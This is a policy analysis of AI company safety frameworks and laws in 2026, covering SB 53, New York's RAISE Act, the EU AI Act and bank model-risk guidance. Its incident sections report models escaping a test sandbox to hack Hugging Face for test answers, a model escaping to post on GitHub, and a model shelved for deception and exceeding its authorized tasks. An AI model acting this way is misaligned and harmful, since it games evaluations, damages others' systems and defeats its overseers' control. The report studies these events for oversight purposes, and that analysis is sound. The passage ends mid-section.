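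Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the updated threshold in its opening pages. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

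METR saw the private version. Zinner and Brinsa both report that METR calculated that one set of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public wording understated the acceleration. In the policy's example, that factor would mean a gain of roughly 76-fold instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

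In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) read the evidence differently and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. She cited METR's finding that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted evidence.

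On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count progress it expects. It is unclear, however, whether the declaration alone requires outside review of the next Risk Report, since the automatic requirement applies to reports on models that have themselves crossed the threshold.

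This counts against the critics' most pessimistic prediction, that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold so as never to reach it. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a company will be more candid when candor has milder consequences. Under version 3, meeting this threshold calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of the company's own AI development, published reports and closer study of the models' behavior, but not a pause. The critics can fairly reply that Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold only after removing most of what it was meant to trigger.

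Anthropic may also have been candid because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, a reason unrelated to its policy. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the clearest statement about a voluntary safety threshold was in the prospectus, which the law required.

### How free are the outside reviewers?

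METR's work shows that outside review can improve on a company's own account. Anyone who read only the August report would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its private figures suggested. But the terms of these reviews still gave the company a good deal of control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to the company's comments.

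METR later obtained much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rivals speed up their own work. That is a serious reason, and publishing the evidence might have made the danger worse. The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence it can't see, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

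METR could check Anthropic's arithmetic but could not repeat the central measurement the way the engineers in Gujarat did, because nobody can measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

### What OpenAI's framework permits

"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices" (2025), by Sam Coggins and colleagues, analyses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object or a text makes easy or hard for people to do. In the theory's terms, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. Coggins and colleagues examined what the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows. They also compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT.

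The researchers found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue. It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability to cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous models. The researchers found, as the paper's title states, that the framework does not guarantee any risk reduction.

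The first finding is the least damaging, because a policy on catastrophes will leave out most of a catalogue that also covers matters such as unfair treatment and misinformation. The finding about the chief executive matters more. If the person who wants to release a model can also overrule the test, the test can prevent a release only when that person chooses to accept the result. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, since its chief executive and one officer make the final decision in most cases.

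Coggins and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept on one document, and another team could reasonably classify some sentences differently. More importantly, they analyzed what the text permits, not what OpenAI did. A company can do more than a weak policy requires, or interpret a strong one narrowly, as a watchdog accused OpenAI of doing when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI has tightened its rules since then. In August 2026 Axios reported that a revision was coming ("OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..."). "Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026) described new requirements for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model must also pass a review before staff outside research can use it, and another before release. The 2025 framework had tied many of its main safeguards to release, although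 a model can do damage inside the company before then. Whether the new reviews would satisfy Coggins and colleagues depends largely on who can overrule those reviews.

### Who or what stopped the models in 2026?

Both companies changed important plans in 2026 because of safety concerns. A framework can be credited with such a decision only if the company would have acted differently without it, and there is little public evidence about whether either would have.

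OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, comes closest to the sequence of threshold, test and delay. In "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", Reuters (September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A test result therefore appears to have stopped a release, so the alignment tests were not a checkbox exercise.

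It is less clear that the Preparedness Framework was responsible. The main thresholds in its 2025 version concerned biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, not deception. The standards Jain mentioned may have come from the revised rules or from a separate internal policy. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses would pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Chemical companies likewise had their own reasons to prevent accidents. A stronger test of the framework would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people.

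OpenAI's pauses have a more obvious cause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, it had announced a shorter list of suspended work and paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. A company can stop work without a written threshold when a model gains access it shouldn't have, though a written procedure may help it stop faster.

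In September, the incident seems to have changed the rules more than they guided the response. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Companies often add requirements after an accident, some of which become clutter. A working shutdown control is easy to distinguish from clutter because OpenAI can test it in a drill and time the result.

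Anthropic's slowdown had no comparable trigger. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

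The Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required any of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the steps voluntary and presents them as a demonstration of principles he wants written into law. Nine months earlier, version 3 of the policy had removed the general duty to pause, and neither of the two remaining promises to delay obviously applied. Anthropic slowed down after dropping its general commitment to do so, which counts against the view that only a binding promise could produce a delay. It also counts against Karnofsky's argument that a company acting alone would gain little by slowing down, since Amodei evidently thought the step worth taking.

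The policy may still have contributed. The announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI research, and less than four weeks after METR published its assessment. Both documents exist largely because, under the policy, the company had to watch for this danger and work toward outside review. Amodei had other motives. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, and he argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and push rivals to follow. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

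The delay was also small compared with the years that Karnofsky feared under the old rules. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The estimate comes from a model and leaves out any effect on other companies or on legislation, though influencing them may have been the main purpose.

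One of the new measures could easily become a written rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had already planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported in October. A waiting period is much easier to define than a doubling of AI progress, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic had waited only if it also disclosed when it finished each model and when its researchers began using it.

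## What changed when frontier safety frameworks became legal duties?

Until recently, companies could choose whether to follow their own frontier safety frameworks. In January 2026 a California law began requiring the largest AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Commission can now examine the most capable models itself. But the companies still write their own frameworks, and two disputes about OpenAI in 2026 depended on what its framework meant.

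### What each law requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company must also summarize its risk assessments in a public report on each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

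SB 53 requires documents and a process, but it doesn't say how dangerous a model may be or how good the safeguards must be. A company breaks the law if it falls short of its own framework, so a weak framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law requires no audit and gives no official the power to test a model. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and those employees may be the Attorney General's best source on what happens inside a company.

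New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes nearly the same duty to publish and follow a framework as in California. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluations from the original bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul still described the aim as "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety", as quoted in Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and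 it kept the outside evaluations that California and New York dropped, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign it must use outside evaluators unless a model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

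| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Documents | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal risk | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
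| Process | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework | Evaluate models, report serious incidents, maintain security |
| Result | None | None | Reduced risk, with no numerical threshold |
| Who can check | The Attorney General, by suing | The Attorney General and the new office | The Commission, which can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

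For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

The laws also cover different models. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its officials can also apply them to smaller models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to CSIS. Developers rarely publish these figures, so Epoch's list is incomplete and outsiders may be unable to tell whether SB 53 covers a given model, much as applicants in New York City couldn't tell whether an employer's hiring tool needed an audit.

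### A dispute over the words "in conjunction with"

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

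Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's rating triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said that the model had not shown this ability.

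OpenAI had put that condition in the new model's safety report. The company conceded that the framework's own wording was "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what it had meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

They also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI seems to have applied different standards of proof, treating the model as capable of dangerous hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy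 because the tests hadn't shown any. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

Under SB 53, a company isn't liable for a misleading statement about its framework if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a court could accept that OpenAI sincerely believed its reading and still rule against it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

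OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the sentence, because a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor, since a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it and change it as needed.

Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't say whether they should do the same with a company's safety framework. If they instead deferred to the company, as American judges increasingly did with employers' antidiscrimination policies, the company would only have to follow whatever it later said the framework meant.

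### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

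SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

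| Kind of incident | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
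| A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer for the state could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state would still have to show that the models used deception, rather than just a technical flaw, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. For the other three kinds of incident, the main obstacle was that they require serious harm.

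Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The change to the incident categories matters because AI disasters will probably be too rare to reveal much about whether a safety rule works. Near misses, in which a control fails but nobody gets hurt, are probably more common and could show which controls are weak.

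The law still partly covered the break-in. It required OpenAI's framework to cover models that evade oversight inside the company, and the Attorney General could sue if OpenAI had failed to follow that framework.

### Had the models crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called "Critical". A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

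Several experts argued that the models had met this definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also thought the models had crossed it on a plain reading, but he noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models had exploited might not include the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating, but said it would review the incident with outside advisers and its own safety committees.

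Since January, SB 53 has required OpenAI to comply with its own framework. Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, but only its contents are OpenAI's choice. If the models were Critical and OpenAI continued to develop them without meeting the framework's conditions, it may have broken the law, whether or not it had to report the break-in.

The promise to halt is also weaker than it sounds. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume once it has specified the necessary standards, even if it has not yet put them into practice. A stricter reading would make the company wait until the safeguards worked, which could take months of further engineering. OpenAI would again be the first to decide which reading was right.

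Less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This showed that the company was willing to admit crossing a threshold, though it did so only after the break-in had made the danger hard to deny.

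### What officials did, and what OpenAI asked for

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general, not including California's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely.

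The letter mentions neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework, so the legal threat came from general laws that apply to any company. The letter was a demand, not a court order. If OpenAI had complied for long, it would have given up an important safety control, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability can't tell whether the model has reached the Critical level.

According to the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI didn't know that its models had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. But OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. If the letter is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its isolation, which would be more serious than an escape it noticed at once.

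On August 21, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

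That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but may miss other warning signs. The day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it described how a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A law built on OpenAI's definition would not make the company report a similar escape unless the model compromised someone else's confidential information.

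Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs when it opposed state rules in 2025. SB 53's framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the danger to start-ups depends largely on whether new duties would have the same revenue threshold.

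The most consequential response may come from the EU. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

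The EU rules suit such incidents better than SB 53 does. The Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has died. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's research prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released by late July. Also, although the duties already applied when the break-in happened, the Commission could not enforce them until August.

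### Did the published frameworks make a difference?

Critics can say that SB 53 required paperwork that didn't address the danger. OpenAI had a published framework, safety reports and a safety committee, and its models still escaped. Hugging Face stopped them, and OpenAI disclosed its part though the law didn't require it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, which suggests that companies had known of incidents they hadn't made public.

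The law may discourage ambitious promises. A company can now be sued for breaking them, so its legal department would have good reason to prefer goals to commitments. KQED cites a recent safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Anthropic dropped its general commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but work on that change had begun long before, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused it.

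Others can point out that the published frameworks gave outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, critics were quoting the company's definition of Critical and its promise to halt. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, when OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now.

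This argument supports publishing frameworks more than it supports SB 53. OpenAI had published its framework before the law required it, so critics could have quoted it anyway. SB 53 added the threat of a lawsuit and meant that OpenAI could no longer withdraw the framework after an embarrassing year. There is no public evidence that the threat has changed a decision about a model, perhaps because the fines are small and no court has yet interpreted the law.

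Supporters saw SB 53 as a transparency law and never expected it to prevent every accident. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it in July 2025 as following a "trust, but verify" approach, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the reasoning as starting with structured transparency so that later rules can rest on evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this case in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. Requiring companies to reveal what they know lets lawmakers act while they are still learning.

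Politics also limited the choices. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. Pho reports that by September Wiener was saying Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

The argument for learning first was a good reason not to write danger thresholds into law in 2025. Anthropic reworded its own threshold for AI research twice in 2026, so legislators would probably have had to keep changing theirs. But the argument doesn't justify the narrow definition of an incident. A law meant to collect evidence should not have let OpenAI decide whether to tell California about the break-in. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, also say the state must ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Some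 of them have since joined the organizations involved, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

California's first official reviews won't necessarily fix this. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must also begin annual reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's reading of the law, those reports would not include the break-in at Hugging Face.

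## Should AI safety sit inside the general compliance program or apart from it?

When a law such as SB 53 makes a safety framework binding, a company has to decide whether to assign AI safety to the compliance department, which already handles privacy, bribery and fraud, or to a separate technical team with its own policy. American banks have long checked their mathematical models as part of ordinary risk management. Anthropic keeps one document for regulators and another for the dangers it considers most serious.

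### What a compliance department already has

The main argument for integration is that compliance staff often already have power. In many banks and hospitals, they can delay a launch, take a dispute to senior managers and report to the board. They also have a budget and work with auditors who know how to check a record against what people did. A new AI safety team has to win all this for itself. Many of the AI reviewers whom Deng and colleagues read about had to fit their work around the product team's schedule.

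Integration can also save work, because one piece of evidence can satisfy several rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer that must follow both the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53. METR marked which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A developer using it could test once whether its model helps people make biological weapons and report the result under both.

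But METR says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it is what METR would recommend without regulation. A company could therefore combine its legal duties efficiently and still lack a good safety policy.

### How banks check their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate their own losses. In April 2011 two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which explains how banks should control these models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

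Suppose a bank wants a new model to set credit card limits. The manager whose department will use it is the model's owner and answers for its performance. The bank enters the model in a firm-wide inventory, with its purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use and the dates of its checks. Validators who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval then examine its theory and data. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults, give or take 28. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce 260, although the cause could be a recession rather than a flaw in the model.

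The guidance sets no fixed tiers, but it calls for more rigorous validation where a model's failure would do more damage. A bank can sort its models by importance and spend most of its validators' time on the top group. It can also use the inventory to find models that depend on the same data or assumptions and could fail together. Finding these shared dependencies would be just as useful for a company with ten AI tools built on one vendor's chatbot.

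The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, this takes incentives, competence and influence. The model's users can't supply it alone, because they seldom complain about errors in their favor. A sales team, for example, may be slow to question a model that approves too many customers. Risk control staff should therefore have the authority to restrict a model's use, and internal auditors should check their work without repeating it.

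A bank can show that its validators have influence by citing cases in which their findings led it to change a model or how it used one. This comes close to testing what would happen without the control, and few other rules on AI call for such evidence so directly.

Even this system produced some unnecessary ritual. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the review could simply affirm earlier validation work. Some people evidently took this to mean a full validation every year. In 2025 the OCC told small community banks that they did not have to validate annually. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* says examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it validated its models if its approach suited its risks.

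### How well the system coped with AI

Public evidence on how model risk management has handled AI consists mostly of interviews and opinion. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, drew on documents and on interviews with regulators, industry groups and four deposit-taking institutions, among others. GAO compared the regulators' guidance with NIST's AI framework and recommended changes only to the credit union regulator's guidance, which covered too few kinds of model in too little detail. GAO did not measure how many faulty models validators had caught.

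Machine learning models are harder to validate when nobody can explain how they reach their results. Regulators told banks that this can hinder independent review and audit. GAO cites the Treasury Department's finding that financial institutions were limiting generative AI to uses where they could accept less explanation. One regional institution was testing a chatbot that answered employees' questions about internal policies. These limits may mean that validation worked as a control, since a bank that can't validate a model should keep it away from loan decisions. But institutions also told GAO that they held back when unsure how the rules applied, and such caution could disappear as soon as regulators loosened the rules.

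Generative AI also fits the 2011 definition of a model poorly, because that definition required quantitative output. A chatbot that scores a loan application would count as a model, but the same chatbot writing to the applicant arguably would not, although the guidance called for a rigorous control process for such tools too. Validators can compare a predicted default with what actually happened, but a letter has no single correct version to compare it with. The vendor may also update the chatbot a month after the bank has validated it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their thoughtful deployment.

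On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The main differences are:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, and agents that act on their own | No mention | Outside the guidance, as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
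| Model risk | Possible "adverse consequences" | Possible "adverse financial consequences" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow it | A matter for examiners | No criticism for that alone |

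Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Validators still need enough independence and standing to get a model changed. However, the Federal Reserve leaves each bank to use its own risk management to decide which controls suit a chatbot or an agent.

The American Banker article argues that removing a framework that doesn't fit is right, but that failing to replace it is dangerous. By June, however, regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

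On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses for AI. The framework tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so the OCC still favors handling AI within the general compliance program (OCC, 2026). It suggests ranking each use by how much damage a failure could do and how much freedom the system has, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

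That is a sensible way to set tiers, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

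Integration gave banks a group of skilled critics with the power to restrict a model, which many AI safety teams lack. It also made the scope of those critics' reviews depend on what regulators chose to cover. If a bank validated models only because examiners expected it to, it could have stopped checking its chatbots in April 2026.

### Why the worst risks may get lost in compliance

People who want AI safety kept apart worry that a compliance department will ask whether the company could be liable rather than whether someone could get hurt. The new definition of model risk illustrates the problem. When a model wrongly rejects a mortgage application, the family may lose a home while the bank loses a little interest. Fair-lending law gives the bank a separate reason to care about some of these cases, but many harms from AI are not covered by any such law.

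Compliance staff may also lack the skill to judge a test. They can confirm that researchers tested the right version of a chatbot before release to see whether it would help someone make biological weapons, but they may not be able to tell whether the researchers asked good questions. Banks overcame this problem by having people with modeling expertise validate their models. It would be harder to overcome at a company that just added AI to the duties of its privacy lawyers.

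The objection about rare disasters is harder to answer. Suppose a company ranks risks by their expected annual cost to the company. Its chatbot misquotes fees to 2,000 customers a year, which costs the company $200 per customer, or $400,000. The chatbot also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs the public $100 billion. The expected public cost is $1 million a year, so the disaster deserves more attention than the fees. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss from the disaster is only $50,000 a year. The company therefore ranks the misquoted fees above the disaster, because their expected cost to it is eight times as high.

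A separate team could work from a list based on harm to the public. But it would still depend on the company for its budget, so separation helps only if senior managers accept that list when it costs them money. A compliance department could use the same list if its managers told it to. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework already suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

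### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said the framework would address SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic says in the policy that it wants to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, rather than expand the text "to address every obligation we face".

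The two documents differ in what they cover and in who can hold Anthropic to them:

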